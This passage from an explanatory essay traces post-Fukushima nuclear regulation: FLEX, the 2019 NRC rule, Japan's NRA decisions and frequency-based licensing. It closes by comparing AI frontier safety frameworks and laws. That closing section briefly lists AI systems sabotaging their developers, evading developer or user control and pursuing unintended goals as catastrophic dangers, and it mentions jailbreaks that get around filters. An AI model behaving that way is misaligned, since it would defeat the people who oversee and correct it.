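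- **Equipment from off site.** Two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, hold larger pumps and generators, which they aim to deliver to any plant within 24 hours. The plant must then be able to keep the three functions going indefinitely.

The portable equipment can be fairly small because decay heat falls quickly. A day after shutdown, a large reactor needs roughly 780 liters of water a minute. A truck-towed pump can supply that much if operators have first lowered the reactor's pressure. Crews at Fukushima had trouble connecting power trucks, so American plants installed connection points in advance, usually at least two for each function. The industry also standardized the fittings so that pumps from the depots would connect.

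This approach resembles the symptom-based procedures that followed Three Mile Island. A crew with a working pump and a place to connect it needs to know little about why the power failed. Earthquakes, floods, storms and unanalyzed accident sequences all lead to the same few needs. Unlike a list of accidents, a rule written around those needs can cover causes that nobody anticipated.

But FLEX still relied partly on the design basis. The industry's guidance, which the NRC accepted, let owners assume that batteries and electrical panels would survive if they stood in buildings that met the plant's design standards. At Fukushima, the flood destroyed or cut off this equipment in Units 1, 2 and 4. A plant whose design flood is too low could lose the installed equipment that the first phase depends on, and perhaps the portable pumps too if they are stored at the same level.

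FLEX is also meant mainly to prevent a core from melting. For accidents in which the core does melt, plants had voluntary management guidelines, but inspections in 2011 found that owners maintained them unevenly. The NRC staff proposed making the guidelines compulsory, but in August 2015 the commissioners told them to remove the provision, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Rejects Recommendation to Require Nuclear Plant Owners to Establish Plans*. The staff had called the guidelines an essential part of the regulatory framework but estimated that the benefit would be small because core melts are rare. The task force had described this problem with the cost test four years earlier.

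### The new floods and earthquakes

The design floods of American plants varied more than one would expect under common rules. The task force found that some plants were not designed for the worst flood considered physically plausible at their site. Some adjacent reactors had different design floods because the NRC had licensed them at different times. Owners had treated dam failures inconsistently, and plants on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts had no tsunami analysis in their licences, though the task force did not expect tsunamis to be the worst flood there. Some plants depended on crews putting up sandbags and temporary walls in time.

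The task force was particularly concerned about floods because a small rise in water level can make the consequences much worse, a cliff-edge effect like the one at Fukushima Daiichi. It recommended that the NRC order every owner to recalculate its plant's flood and earthquake hazards with current methods, upgrade the plant if necessary, and reassess the hazards every ten years.

The NRC did part of this. On the day it issued the three orders, it sent owners a formal request for information under section 50.54(f) of its rules, which required them to answer but not to upgrade their plants. Owners had to inspect their existing flood and earthquake protection and recalculate the hazards. The flood calculations had to cover every plausible source, including heavy rain on the site, rivers, storm surges, tsunamis and broken dams. The ten-yearly check did not become a rule, and NRC staff took on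 monitoring for new hazard information instead.

Bloomberg reporters reviewed the correspondence in 2019 and counted 54 plants, out of about 60, facing at least one flood hazard that their design had not allowed for. The hazard was intense rain on the site for 53 of them and a river or stream for 25. A plant on this list was not necessarily in danger, because rainwater might exceed the calculated level by only a few centimeters for an hour, at a door that keeps water out. But the count shows how outdated design floods can become, even in a country whose rules had required a safety margin over the historical record since 1971.

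### The 2019 rule and the old hazards

Orders apply to particular licences, so the NRC set out to replace them with a general rule. In 2015 the commissioners told owners that their FLEX strategies needed to address the recalculated floods. The staff included this requirement in *Draft Final Rule*, which McCree (2016) sent to the commissioners that December. The draft also required owners to combine the new strategies with their existing emergency procedures.

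The commissioners approved a shorter version of the rule by three votes to two on 24 January 2019, as Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events* reported. The rule, section 50.155, took effect that September. It still applied to operating plants in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*. The rule made the orders on FLEX and fuel-pool gauges permanent and generally applicable, but it requires owners to protect FLEX equipment only against natural events as large as those in the plant's original design basis.

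Suppose a plant's design flood is 6 meters above sea level and the owner's new calculation gives 7.5. The rule does not require emergency pumps to survive events worse than the design basis, even though they are meant for such events, so the owner may keep them in a shed at 6.5 meters. A flood of 7 meters could then disable both the plant's generators and the pumps meant to replace them.

Svinicki, by then the NRC's chairman, formed the majority with Annie Caputo and David Wright. According to *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, their main reason was that the request for information was still in force, so the NRC could look at each plant's new hazards and require action where needed. They also wanted a rule that set goals and let owners choose how to meet them, and they were not persuaded that a uniform duty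 passed the NRC's test for imposing new requirements on licensed plants.

Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. Baran objected that the rule let plants base their preparations on hazard estimates that were typically decades old, made when engineers knew much less about earthquakes and floods. The NRC had asked owners for better estimates and received them, but the majority declined to make them binding.

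The dissenters had the stronger argument on the rule itself, although it does not follow that any particular plant became unsafe. The majority had a reasonable point about flexibility, since a river flood usually gives days of warning and an owner could move its pumps uphill instead of building a higher shed. Many owners had also already adapted their strategies to the recalculated floods, so the practical difference at those plants may have been small. But a rule could have allowed both solutions while still requiring the strategy to work in the recalculated flood. Without that requirement, an owner that later drops its plan to move the pumps may still comply with section 50.155, and the NRC would have to justify a separate order to stop it.

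### Design extension conditions and the stress tests

The IAEA adopted a category close to the one the NRC rejected. Its 2012 design standard requires designers to consider "design extension conditions", accidents that are more severe than design-basis accidents or involve additional failures. Apostolakis quoted the standard in his vote because it also specifies how to identify these accidents, by combining engineering judgment, deterministic analysis and probabilistic assessment. Analysts may use realistic assumptions for them instead of the pessimistic ones required for design-basis accidents, which makes it practical to consider more of them. The IAEA later divided the category into accidents without serious fuel damage and accidents in which the core melts.

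IAEA standards bind a country only if it adopts them, and this one was written mainly for new plants. In 2014 WENRA, the association of western European regulators, agreed on similar requirements for existing reactors. Finland and France had used categories of this kind before 2011, as the task force had pointed out.

Design extension conditions are still a list, though a longer one. In the European "stress tests" of 2011 and 2012, by contrast, plant owners had to work out how high a flood or how strong an earthquake would damage the fuel, rather than whether the plant could survive one of a chosen size. Fifteen European Union countries took part, along with Switzerland and Ukraine. For losses of power and cooling water, owners had to assume that each layer of protection failed in turn, however unlikely that was, and work out how many hours the crew would have at each step.

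Under the conventional test, TEPCO compared its flood estimate for Fukushima Daiichi, 5.7 or 6.1 meters, with the height of the plant's protection, and the plant passed after TEPCO raised the seawater pumps. Under a stress test, TEPCO would have had to raise the assumed water level until something failed. It would have reported that the plant would lose the pumps just above the design tsunami, and the generators, switchgear and some of the batteries almost together at a little over 10 meters. TEPCO could have found this from the building drawings, without settling the dispute over the trench. The cost of sealing the rooms would then have mattered more than the seismologists' forecast.

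The European Commission reported in October 2012 that the tests had found four reactors, in two countries, where operators would have less than an hour to restore cooling after losing all power or the heat sink. It estimated that improvements across the EU would cost €10 billion to €25 billion. France's regulator ordered a "hardened core" of equipment that must survive events well beyond the design basis, including an extra diesel generator for each reactor.

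The tests had limits. Owners did the calculations, and teams from other countries reviewed them largely on paper and visited only some of the plants. A search for cliff edges also does not estimate their frequency, so a regulator cannot use it to decide which one to deal with first or when a margin is large enough. The tests increased the severity only of hazards that the organizers had specified, so they would have missed a cliff edge caused by anything else, such as a software fault that affects several safety systems.

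### Japan's compulsory rules

Japan changed its regulation more than the United States or most of Europe did. In September 2012 it abolished NISA and gave its work to a new independent body, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The revised law made previously voluntary severe accident measures compulsory and applied the new standards to existing plants. This gave the regulator clear power to change an old plant's design basis, which NISA's defenders had said NISA lacked.

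The NRA's rules took effect in July 2013. Owners must set a design tsunami that exceeds the largest on record and keep the water out with seawalls and watertight doors. They must also assume that these and other protections fail, and provide mobile power, alternative ways to inject water and lower the reactor's pressure, and measures to protect the containment from a melted core. The rules thus now require the sealed rooms that Justice Miura thought TEPCO should have built before 2011. Within a fixed period, owners must also add a separate backup control facility in case of terrorist attacks.

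Every reactor in Japan had to pass a new review before it could run again, so the owner bore the cost of delay. In the United States, the NRC has to justify a new requirement while the plant keeps running. Missing a deadline could also shut down a Japanese reactor. In March 2020 Kyushu Electric shut one down at its Sendai plant because it had not finished a required counterterrorism facility in time.

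### Tsuruga, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and Hamaoka

In November 2024 the NRA rejected a reactor restart under the new rules for the first time, at Unit 2 of the Tsuruga plant on the Sea of Japan. The rules forbid building important safety structures above a fault that may move, which generally means one that has moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. The NRA could not rule out that a fault found about 300 meters from the reactor building was active and continued underneath it. The owner, Japan Atomic Power, disputed this and said it would keep investigating.

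The refusal at Tsuruga put the burden of proof on the owner, so doubt kept the plant shut, whereas in 2008 TEPCO had treated doubts about the trench as a reason to wait and kept Fukushima running. The NRA had also found in 2020 that Tsuruga's owner had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its application, and had suspended the review as a result. But Tsuruga was a relatively easy case to refuse, because the rule is a simple prohibition and new equipment can't change where a reactor sits in relation to a fault.

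In July 2007 a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck 19 kilometers from Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's seven-reactor plant in Niigata. It started a transformer fire and damaged the firefighting water supply, and the plant's own fire brigade could not put the fire out. After 2011 TEPCO built a seawall rising 15 meters above sea level and put backup power and water on higher ground. The NRA approved Units 6 and 7 in 2017.

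But in 2021 the NRA barred TEPCO from operating the plant because of security failures. An employee had entered the control room with a colleague's identity card, and intrusion detectors had been broken for long periods. The NRA lifted the ban in December 2023. TEPCO then prioritized Unit 6 because Unit 7 was going to miss the deadline for its counterterrorism facility. It restarted Unit 6 on 21 January 2026, its first reactor restart since the Fukushima accident. It began shutting the reactor down the next day after an alarm sounded while operators were withdrawing control rods, and started it again in February.

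Kashiwazaki-Kariwa is much better equipped for a flood or blackout than Fukushima Daiichi was. The ban, however, resulted from problems with how TEPCO ran the plant, not from concerns about tsunamis or melted cores. The NRA found these problems through inspections and could not have identified them from any list of accidents.

The Hamaoka plant, on the coast southwest of Tokyo, is near the Nankai Trough, where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric, had been seeking approval to restart Units 3 and 4. In January 2026 the company disclosed that it might have misled Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority about the plant's design earthquake. It had told the regulator that it simulated 20 versions of the ground motion under slightly different conditions and used the one closest to the average. But it had made several sets of 20 and chosen among them. In later work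 it had picked the motion it wanted first, then assembled a set in which that motion was closest to the average.

An invented example shows how much freedom this gives an analyst. Suppose that the strength of the simulated motions varies with a standard deviation of 20 percent. The average of 20 of them then varies much less, by

20% ÷ √20 ≈ 4.5%

An analyst who makes ten sets and keeps the lowest can expect an average only about 7 percent below the true one. An analyst who picks the motion first has no such limit, because they can find 19 others that average out to almost any chosen value.

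The NRA stopped its review and began inspecting the company, and its chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called the conduct a fabrication. But its examiners had broadly accepted the design earthquake in 2023, and the NRA learned of the problem only through a tip from outside the agency in 2025. Its rules had made the standard much stricter, but it still relied on the owner's calculations, as NISA had. The compulsory severe accident equipment only partly protects against this kind of error, because owners design its mountings and storage to withstand the same earthquake.

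## Choosing accidents by their estimated frequency

All the rules described so far start with people choosing which accidents to consider. A designer can instead start from a risk assessment, estimate how often each accident would happen, and use the estimate to decide how much protection the plant needs. F. R. Farmer proposed something similar in 1967, and WASH-1400 had worked out the techniques by 1975. In 2020 the NRC endorsed a complete licensing method of this kind for new reactors that differ from the large water-cooled plants that the old list was written for.

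### The NEI 18-04 method

The method appeared in *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019), an early version of guideline NEI 18-04 from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The NRC endorsed a revised version in Regulatory Guide 1.233.

Designers first list initiating events, such as a failed pump or an earthquake. Each one starts an event tree like those in WASH-1400, and each path through the tree is an event sequence. Designers put sequences in the same family if they begin alike and end in a similar release, so ten nearly identical leaks count as one kind of accident.

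They then sort the families by average frequency for the whole plant, so a site with several small reactors must include accidents that affect more than one. A family that occurs at least once in 100 years is an anticipated occurrence, one that occurs between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years is a design-basis event, and one that occurs between once in 10,000 and once in 2 million years is a beyond-design-basis event. Rarer families stay in the risk assessment, where analysts check them for cliff edges.

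Designers next compare each family with the frequency-consequence target, a line on a graph much like Farmer's. The graph plots how often a family occurs against the radiation dose a person would receive at the plant's boundary over 30 days. The line passes through 1 rem once in 100 years, 25 rem once in 10,000 years and 750 rem once in 2 million years. Multiplying each dose by its frequency gives 0.01, 0.0025 and about 0.0004 rem a year, so the target is stricter for large accidents than a line of constant risk would be. A dose of 750 rem would probably kill, and once in 2 million years, or 5 in 10 million a year, is the NRC's 1986 safety goal for prompt death. Designers use the target to judge margins. They also add up the risk from all the families and compare the total with the safety goals.

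Suppose a small reactor loses its main cooling pumps once in 10 years. An ordinary backup system fails to take over in 1 of 100 such events, and a passive system, in which air carries heat away from the vessel without a pump, fails in 1 of 1,000. Losing the pumps alone is an anticipated occurrence. Losing the backup as well happens once in 1,000 years, which makes it a design-basis event. Losing all three happens once in a million years, which is beyond the design basis, and at that frequency the target allows a dose of roughly 500 rem.

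This method still uses design-basis accidents, but the designer derives them from the design-basis events. The designer chooses a set of equipment that can handle every one of these events by itself and classes it as safety-related. For each event, the analyst then assumes that only this equipment works, uses pessimistic inputs, and must show a dose of no more than 25 rem. In the example, the passive system would have to cool the reactor alone, even though the ordinary backup would work 99 times in 100.

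In the last step, a panel reviews defense in depth by asking whether the plant depends too heavily on any one feature or estimate. Under the guideline, if the plausible range of a family's frequency crosses the boundary between two bands, the designer evaluates the family in both.

### Part 53

The NRC affirmed Part 53, its optional licensing route based on risk assessment, on 25 March 2026. The rule took effect on 29 April, according to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications* (2026).

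An applicant must analyze design-basis accidents and show that the dose at the plant's boundary would not exceed 25 rem over two hours (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). The 25 rem limit dates from the 1962 siting rule. Other licensing events have separate, risk-based criteria. Campbell explains that applicants propose their own measures of total risk and objectives for these events, then show that the design meets them. The risk assessment must cover failures inside the plant, external hazards, accidents involving several reactor modules, and unusual fuels or coolants. It also helps determine which equipment is safety-related and how much emergency planning and security the plant needs.

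Equipment that is not safety-related may still be "safety-significant" because it reduces risk. Developers can build such equipment to commercial standards if it needs no special treatment. The relief valve at Three Mile Island would probably have counted as safety-significant.

In July 2026, the NRC said it had not issued any licence or approval under Part 53, so these requirements had not been tested on any plant.

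### The July 2026 proposal

Part 53 leaves the older licensing routes, Parts 50 and 52, in place. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations. Section 5(h) called for "determinate and data-backed thresholds", where feasible, so that safety assessments would focus on credible, realistic risks. The NRC issued its response on 1 July 2026 as one of 17 measures in a package. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the package would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

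The existing rules use the term "design basis event" to decide which equipment is safety-related, but the general definitions in Part 50 do not define it. The proposal defines it as an initiating event that happens at least as often as a "determinate, data-backed threshold", which must provide an appropriate level of safety and be acceptable to the NRC. A "beyond design basis event" is an initiating event whose frequency is below that threshold but at or above a second one, the "threshold for credibility". Beyond design basis events also include any other event that a regulation specifically requires applicants to consider, such as station blackout or failure to shut down.

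Neither definition contains a number. The numbers are in a draft guide, and an applicant may justify different ones. The table compares the draft guide's numbers with those in NEI 18-04.

| | NEI 18-04 | Draft guide of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What analysts sort | Whole event sequences | Initiating events |
| Design-basis event | Once in 100 to once in 10,000 years | Once in 10,000 years or more often |
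| Beyond-design-basis event | Once in 10,000 to once in 2 million years | Once in 10,000 to once in a million years |
| Anything rarer | Stays in the risk assessment | No regulatory treatment |

Design-basis events still get the traditional pessimistic analysis. For events beyond the design basis, according to slides the NRC presented in August, analysts may assume realistic conditions and that all equipment works unless the event disables it. They must still evaluate the main uncertainties and any cliff-edge effects. An applicant need not analyze events expected less than once in a million years unless another regulation requires it. Unlike Farmer's graph, the draft guide thus sets a frequency below which a designer may ignore some accidents.

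Besides events chosen by frequency, design-basis events include any single operator action or control-system failure that could put the plant in an undesirable state. In limited cases, they also include an initiating event combined with one independent failure of ordinary equipment. The accident at Three Mile Island had that form, with a loss of feedwater followed by a stuck relief valve.

The NRC chose to classify initiating events because applicants can do this without a full risk assessment, but the choice changes which accidents the method finds. In an earlier example, a plant lost its grid connection once in 20 years, and then lost both emergency generators, through independent failures or shared causes, once in 1,700 such events. NEI 18-04 classifies the resulting blackout, which happens once in 34,000 years, as a beyond-design-basis event. The July proposal instead classifies the initiating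 event, the loss of the grid, as a design-basis event. The traditional analysis then assumes that one generator fails and the other starts, so it leaves out the blackout. Plants would still have to deal with the blackout, but only because of the separate 1988 rule.

The new category resembles the "extended design basis" that the NRC's task force recommended in 2011 and the commissioners dropped in 2014. The draft guide provides the sorting method that George Apostolakis found missing then, but not the systematic search at each plant that he wanted.

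The definitions would be mandatory for applications submitted at least 180 days after the rule takes effect and voluntary for existing plants. The NRC estimated that it would publish the final rule in December 2026. By late November it had finalized other rules under the executive order but had not published a final version of the July package. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes one of the finalized rules, on reusing data from government demonstration reactors, and Campbell describes another, on contested licensing hearings.

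The NRC has also proposed a separate route for microreactors, Part 57, which would let an applicant analyze a "maximum credible accident", an old AEC term. If even that accident would give people nearby only a small dose, its exact frequency hardly matters, though someone must still decide which accidents are credible.

The same question applies to the siting rules in the July package, which would relax the requirements for a reactor whose unmitigated accident would give a dose of less than 25 rem at the boundary. At a meeting on 8 July, ACRS member Thomas Roberts asked the staff which accidents applicants would have to consider. According to the transcript, NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), the answer was accidents that an external hazard could credibly cause.

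### An event near the boundaries

Suppose analysts estimate that a flood deep enough to reach a plant's generators occurs once in 100,000 years, and that the true frequency could be ten times higher or lower. Under the draft guide, this flood is beyond the design basis, so analysts can treat it realistically and assume that any pump the water does not reach will work.

If the flood occurs once in 10,000 years, it is a design-basis event, and the analyst must use pessimistic inputs, count only safety-grade equipment, and assume one further failure. If it occurs once in a million years, it is barely within the lower band, and any smaller estimate removes it from the analysis. Depending on its estimated frequency, the same flood could therefore determine where the generators are placed or have no effect on the licence.

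The choice of average can also determine whether an event is in the design basis. Suppose the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a 90 percent chance that the true value is within a factor of ten of the middle estimate. The high values pull the mean up to about 2.7 times the middle estimate, so an event with a middle estimate of once in 25,000 years has a mean frequency slightly above once in 10,000 years. An analyst who uses the mean, as NEI 18-04 does, would put this event in the design basis, but one who uses the middle estimate would not.

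Tenfold uncertainty in an estimated accident frequency is not unusual. In the 1990s, plant owners' risk studies underestimated the frequency of grid failures by factors of up to 39, even though these failures are common enough to be counted directly.

The frequency of rare events is much harder to estimate. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If an event has never happened in that time, we can conclude from this record alone, with 95 percent confidence, only that it happens less than about once in 6,700 reactor-years (3 divided by 20,000 is 0.00015 per reactor-year). That is not enough to put the event below the design-basis threshold. For most events below that threshold, the estimate has to come from a model, a shorter record of parts failing, or expert judgment, so calling it "data-backed" overstates the evidence.

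### The Fukushima estimates

The NRC mostly uses separate guides to set the size of the natural hazards that plants must be designed for, but the July thresholds can be applied by analogy to the Fukushima estimates. The plant's main buildings stood at an elevation of 10 meters and its seawater pumps at 4 meters.

| Estimate | Frequency | Band in the draft guide |
|---|---|---|
| Government forecast, taken at face value (13.7–15.7 meters on land) | About once in 500 years | Design basis |
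| The same forecast, given one chance in ten of being right | About once in 5,000 years | Design basis |
| Repeat of the Jogan tsunami (8.7–9.2 meters at the coast) | About once in 1,000 years | Design basis |
| TEPCO's 2006 trial estimate for a wave above 10 meters | Once in 100,000 to once in a million years | Beyond design basis |
| JSCE method (5.7–6.1 meters) | None given | Cannot be sorted |

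Under the first three estimates, TEPCO would have had to design for a much higher wave. The government forecast would have been below the threshold only if TEPCO had given it less than a 5 percent chance of being right, since one-twentieth of once in 500 years is once in 10,000 years. To ignore the forecast completely, TEPCO would have needed to put that chance below 1 in 2,000. Few people could have defended being so sure that the forecast was wrong when the trench had only a few centuries of records.

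TEPCO's own estimate instead puts the wave beyond the design basis, near the frequency below which an applicant could ignore it. Even then, an evaluation of cliff-edge effects should have found that water above 10 meters would disable nearly all the power at once. The dispute would have moved from whether the wave was credible to what TEPCO had to do about it.

A numerical threshold would probably have helped at Fukushima, but only if someone other than TEPCO had reviewed the choice of estimate. TEPCO had a strong financial interest in the lowest estimate, and NISA did not check even the calculations that TEPCO adopted.

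### The case for sorting by frequency

Jacqueline Tulip of the NRC staff told the ACRS that the old list of accidents relied on judgment and on operating experience with large water-cooled reactors, and did not always suit newer designs. A reactor cooled by liquid metal or molten salt at low pressure cannot lose its coolant in a burst of steam, so the large pipe break is a poor test of its safety. It may have other dangerous accidents that are not on the list. Applicants and staff have spent much time debating which requirements such a design needs exemptions from.

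The method also directs effort toward accidents that actually happen. Kevin Coyne, also of the staff, said the NRC had compared its thresholds with decades of operating data. The sudden ejection of a control rod, one of the classic design-basis accidents, would probably drop to a lower category. But the loss of a safety-grade electrical panel, which happens about once in 1,000 years, would become a design-basis event, and Coyne expected that to be difficult for existing plants. The staff wants any existing plant that adopts the thresholds to adopt all of them, so that an owner cannot drop the rare accidents without adding the newly included ones.

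Some old requirements would remain regardless of how frequent the accidents were estimated to be. Applicants would still have to assume a large release of radioactive material into the containment, as in the 1962 siting rule. They would also still have to analyze the large pipe break, because it has its own regulation, although another part of the package would let owners use a more realistic analysis for the largest breaks.

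Jon Facemire of NEI called the thresholds reasonable and in line with precedent. But NEI 18-04 requires designers to consider accidents down to once in 2 million years, and he asked whether they could now use the new rule to justify stopping at once in a million. The guidance for Part 57 has thresholds different from both. If these differences remain, the accidents a plant must survive will depend partly on which route its developer chooses.

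### What the estimates leave out

A risk assessment can estimate the frequency of an accident only if somebody has thought of it. This completeness problem was one of Stephen Hanauer's early objections to risk assessment. An early draft of an NRC guide in the ACRS papers calls it "essential to identify a comprehensive set of licensing events", covering every source of radioactive material, every hazard and every operating state. Analysts can search systematically, but no test can show that they have found every accident. A missing accident sequence adds nothing to the calculated total, so gaps in the analysis make a plant look safer.

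A fixed list can also omit accidents that nobody thought to analyze. But its pessimistic assumptions leave spare capacity, which sometimes helps in such an accident, as the containment did at Three Mile Island. Realistic analysis of rare events removes some of that capacity. The NRC presents this as a benefit of its proposal, which is true if the estimates are good.

The way an applicant groups events can also exclude accidents from analysis. Suppose a plant has ten similar pipe joints, each of which breaks on average once in 2 million years. Each joint falls below the cutoff if counted separately, but together they break once in 200,000 years, which is often enough to require analysis. NEI 18-04 reduces this problem by grouping sequences into families and checking the total risk, and the NRC's draft guide also covers grouping. A reviewer still has to examine how the applicant drew the groups.

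Robert Martin, another ACRS member, worried that applicants could use a low calculated frequency to avoid the analyses of blackout and failure to shut down, and that the exercise would become "a checkbox". He said the NRC had made these analyses fixed requirements because such events were so uncertain. Tulip replied that the proposal does not remove the requirements, but agreed that a low estimate might support a request for an exemption. Coyne said that applicants could also propose definitions that eliminated those events, and that the staff would judge such proposals case by case.

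Martin also doubted that past data would describe future plants. He raised this concern about another part of the package, which would let owners change their calculation methods without prior NRC approval if they followed an approved checking program. Engineers increasingly use AI tools to write safety codes, he said, and the results can be almost impossible to read. The existing data on the reliability of safety codes comes from codes that people wrote. Kevin Heller of the staff agreed that AI-written codes needed extra caution, and Craig Harrington, another member, noted that the NRC could demand suitable safeguards when it approved a program.

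Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said he had not had time to study the whole package, but he objected to its direction. He argued that public confidence depends on uniform standards that do not rest on the staff's discretion, and that moving away from them was "going in the direction of chaos". That overstates the change, since much of the fixed core remains. But he and Facemire, who disagree about most of the package, both identified the weakness of having several thresholds. If the NRC put the numbers in the rule, the same numbers would apply to every applicant, and lowering them would require a public rulemaking.

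### Pressure on the numbers

A developer who can move an event from one frequency band to another by revising an estimate saves money on equipment and analysis. Choosing the more favorable of two respectable models may be enough, without falsifying anything, as TEPCO's choices and Chubu Electric's selection of earthquake motions show in different degrees. A fixed list of accidents gives an applicant less room to do this, because nobody has to estimate how often the largest pipe breaks.

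The method therefore needs experienced reviewers, and the NRC has been losing them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", as quoted in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts.

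The ACRS, which pressed the question of core melting in 1966 when the AEC preferred not to, would also have a smaller role under a rule the NRC published on 17 November 2026. *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the rule would limit the committee to reviews required by law and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, though the commissioners could still ask it to review a particular question. The rule would also end the committee's power to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, said the change reflected its mission. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

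## The dangers that AI companies and laws list in advance, 2023–2026

AI developers began listing dangers in 2023, before any law required it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a test version of its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In these documents, known as frontier safety frameworks, companies name the ways their models could cause catastrophic harm, the abilities that would make each harm a real prospect, and the safeguards they will add once a model has those abilities.

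### What is on the lists

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 lists four dangers. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one covering known weapons and the other new ones. The third is sabotage by AI systems that a company relies on heavily, and the fourth is AI that automates research so thoroughly that progress speeds up dramatically.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the High level in any of these areas, OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined area for automated AI research and misalignment (an AI pursuing goals that its developer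 did not intend).

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most powerful models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four "systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

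California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework for handling "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
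- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators passed in 2025 set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but amendments in 2026 brought its definition close to California's.

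| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Research only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | If no person oversees them |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not separately | No |
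| Loss of control or sabotage by AI | Yes | Research only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

"Research only" marks dangers that OpenAI studies but has set no thresholds for. Only chemical and biological weapons are on every list. The lists also differ in how much harm counts. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

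Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, but they were the first danger to reach OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, concluded that the company's Astra model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Companies also keep separate documents for regulators, which can list dangers that their own policies leave out. Anthropic deals with SB 53's definition in a compliance framework outside its main policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for all four of the EU's risks, including manipulation, which its Preparedness Framework does not track.

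### Biological weapons in Anthropic's framework

A threat model describes who would do the harm, what they lack now, and how an AI model could supply it. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, an individual or small group with something like an undergraduate science degree lacks the knowledge to obtain and use a weapon. In the second, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs lacks the expertise to develop a new weapon, which perhaps only hundreds of people in the world have. Anthropic has in mind weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

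A capability threshold is the point at which a model could fill that gap. To reach the threshold for the first threat model, a model must be able to "significantly help" such people create or obtain a weapon and deploy it. For the second, it must be able to replace the missing specialist at every stage, from designing the agent to spreading it. Neither threshold is numerical, so someone has to judge when a model has reached it.

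Companies then evaluate their models for the listed dangers. Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 it began requiring an argument that a model is far enough from each threshold instead, because fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. The evidence includes question sets, probing by experts, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. In one trial for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, participants with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those without it on planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

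Anthropic calls these safeguards ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. Classifiers, which are smaller AI models, scan requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Vetted users can get exemptions for legitimate work. Other systems look for misuse afterwards, and the company pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways around the filters. It also protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief could use them to run the model without any filters.

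For the second threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as these to more kinds of use. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, with security at roughly "SL4", a level defined by the research institute RAND and meant to stop most operations by the leading state-backed hackers. Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry recommendations on its own.

The last step is the decision to release a model or keep using it. Every three to six months, staff draft a Risk Report, in which they must explain why the benefits of the company's models justify the remaining risks. The chief executive and a designated responsible scaling officer decide whether the assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest. If the case depends heavily on competitors' models posing similar risks, the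 board and the trust must approve the report. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, so the release does not have to wait for the next report.

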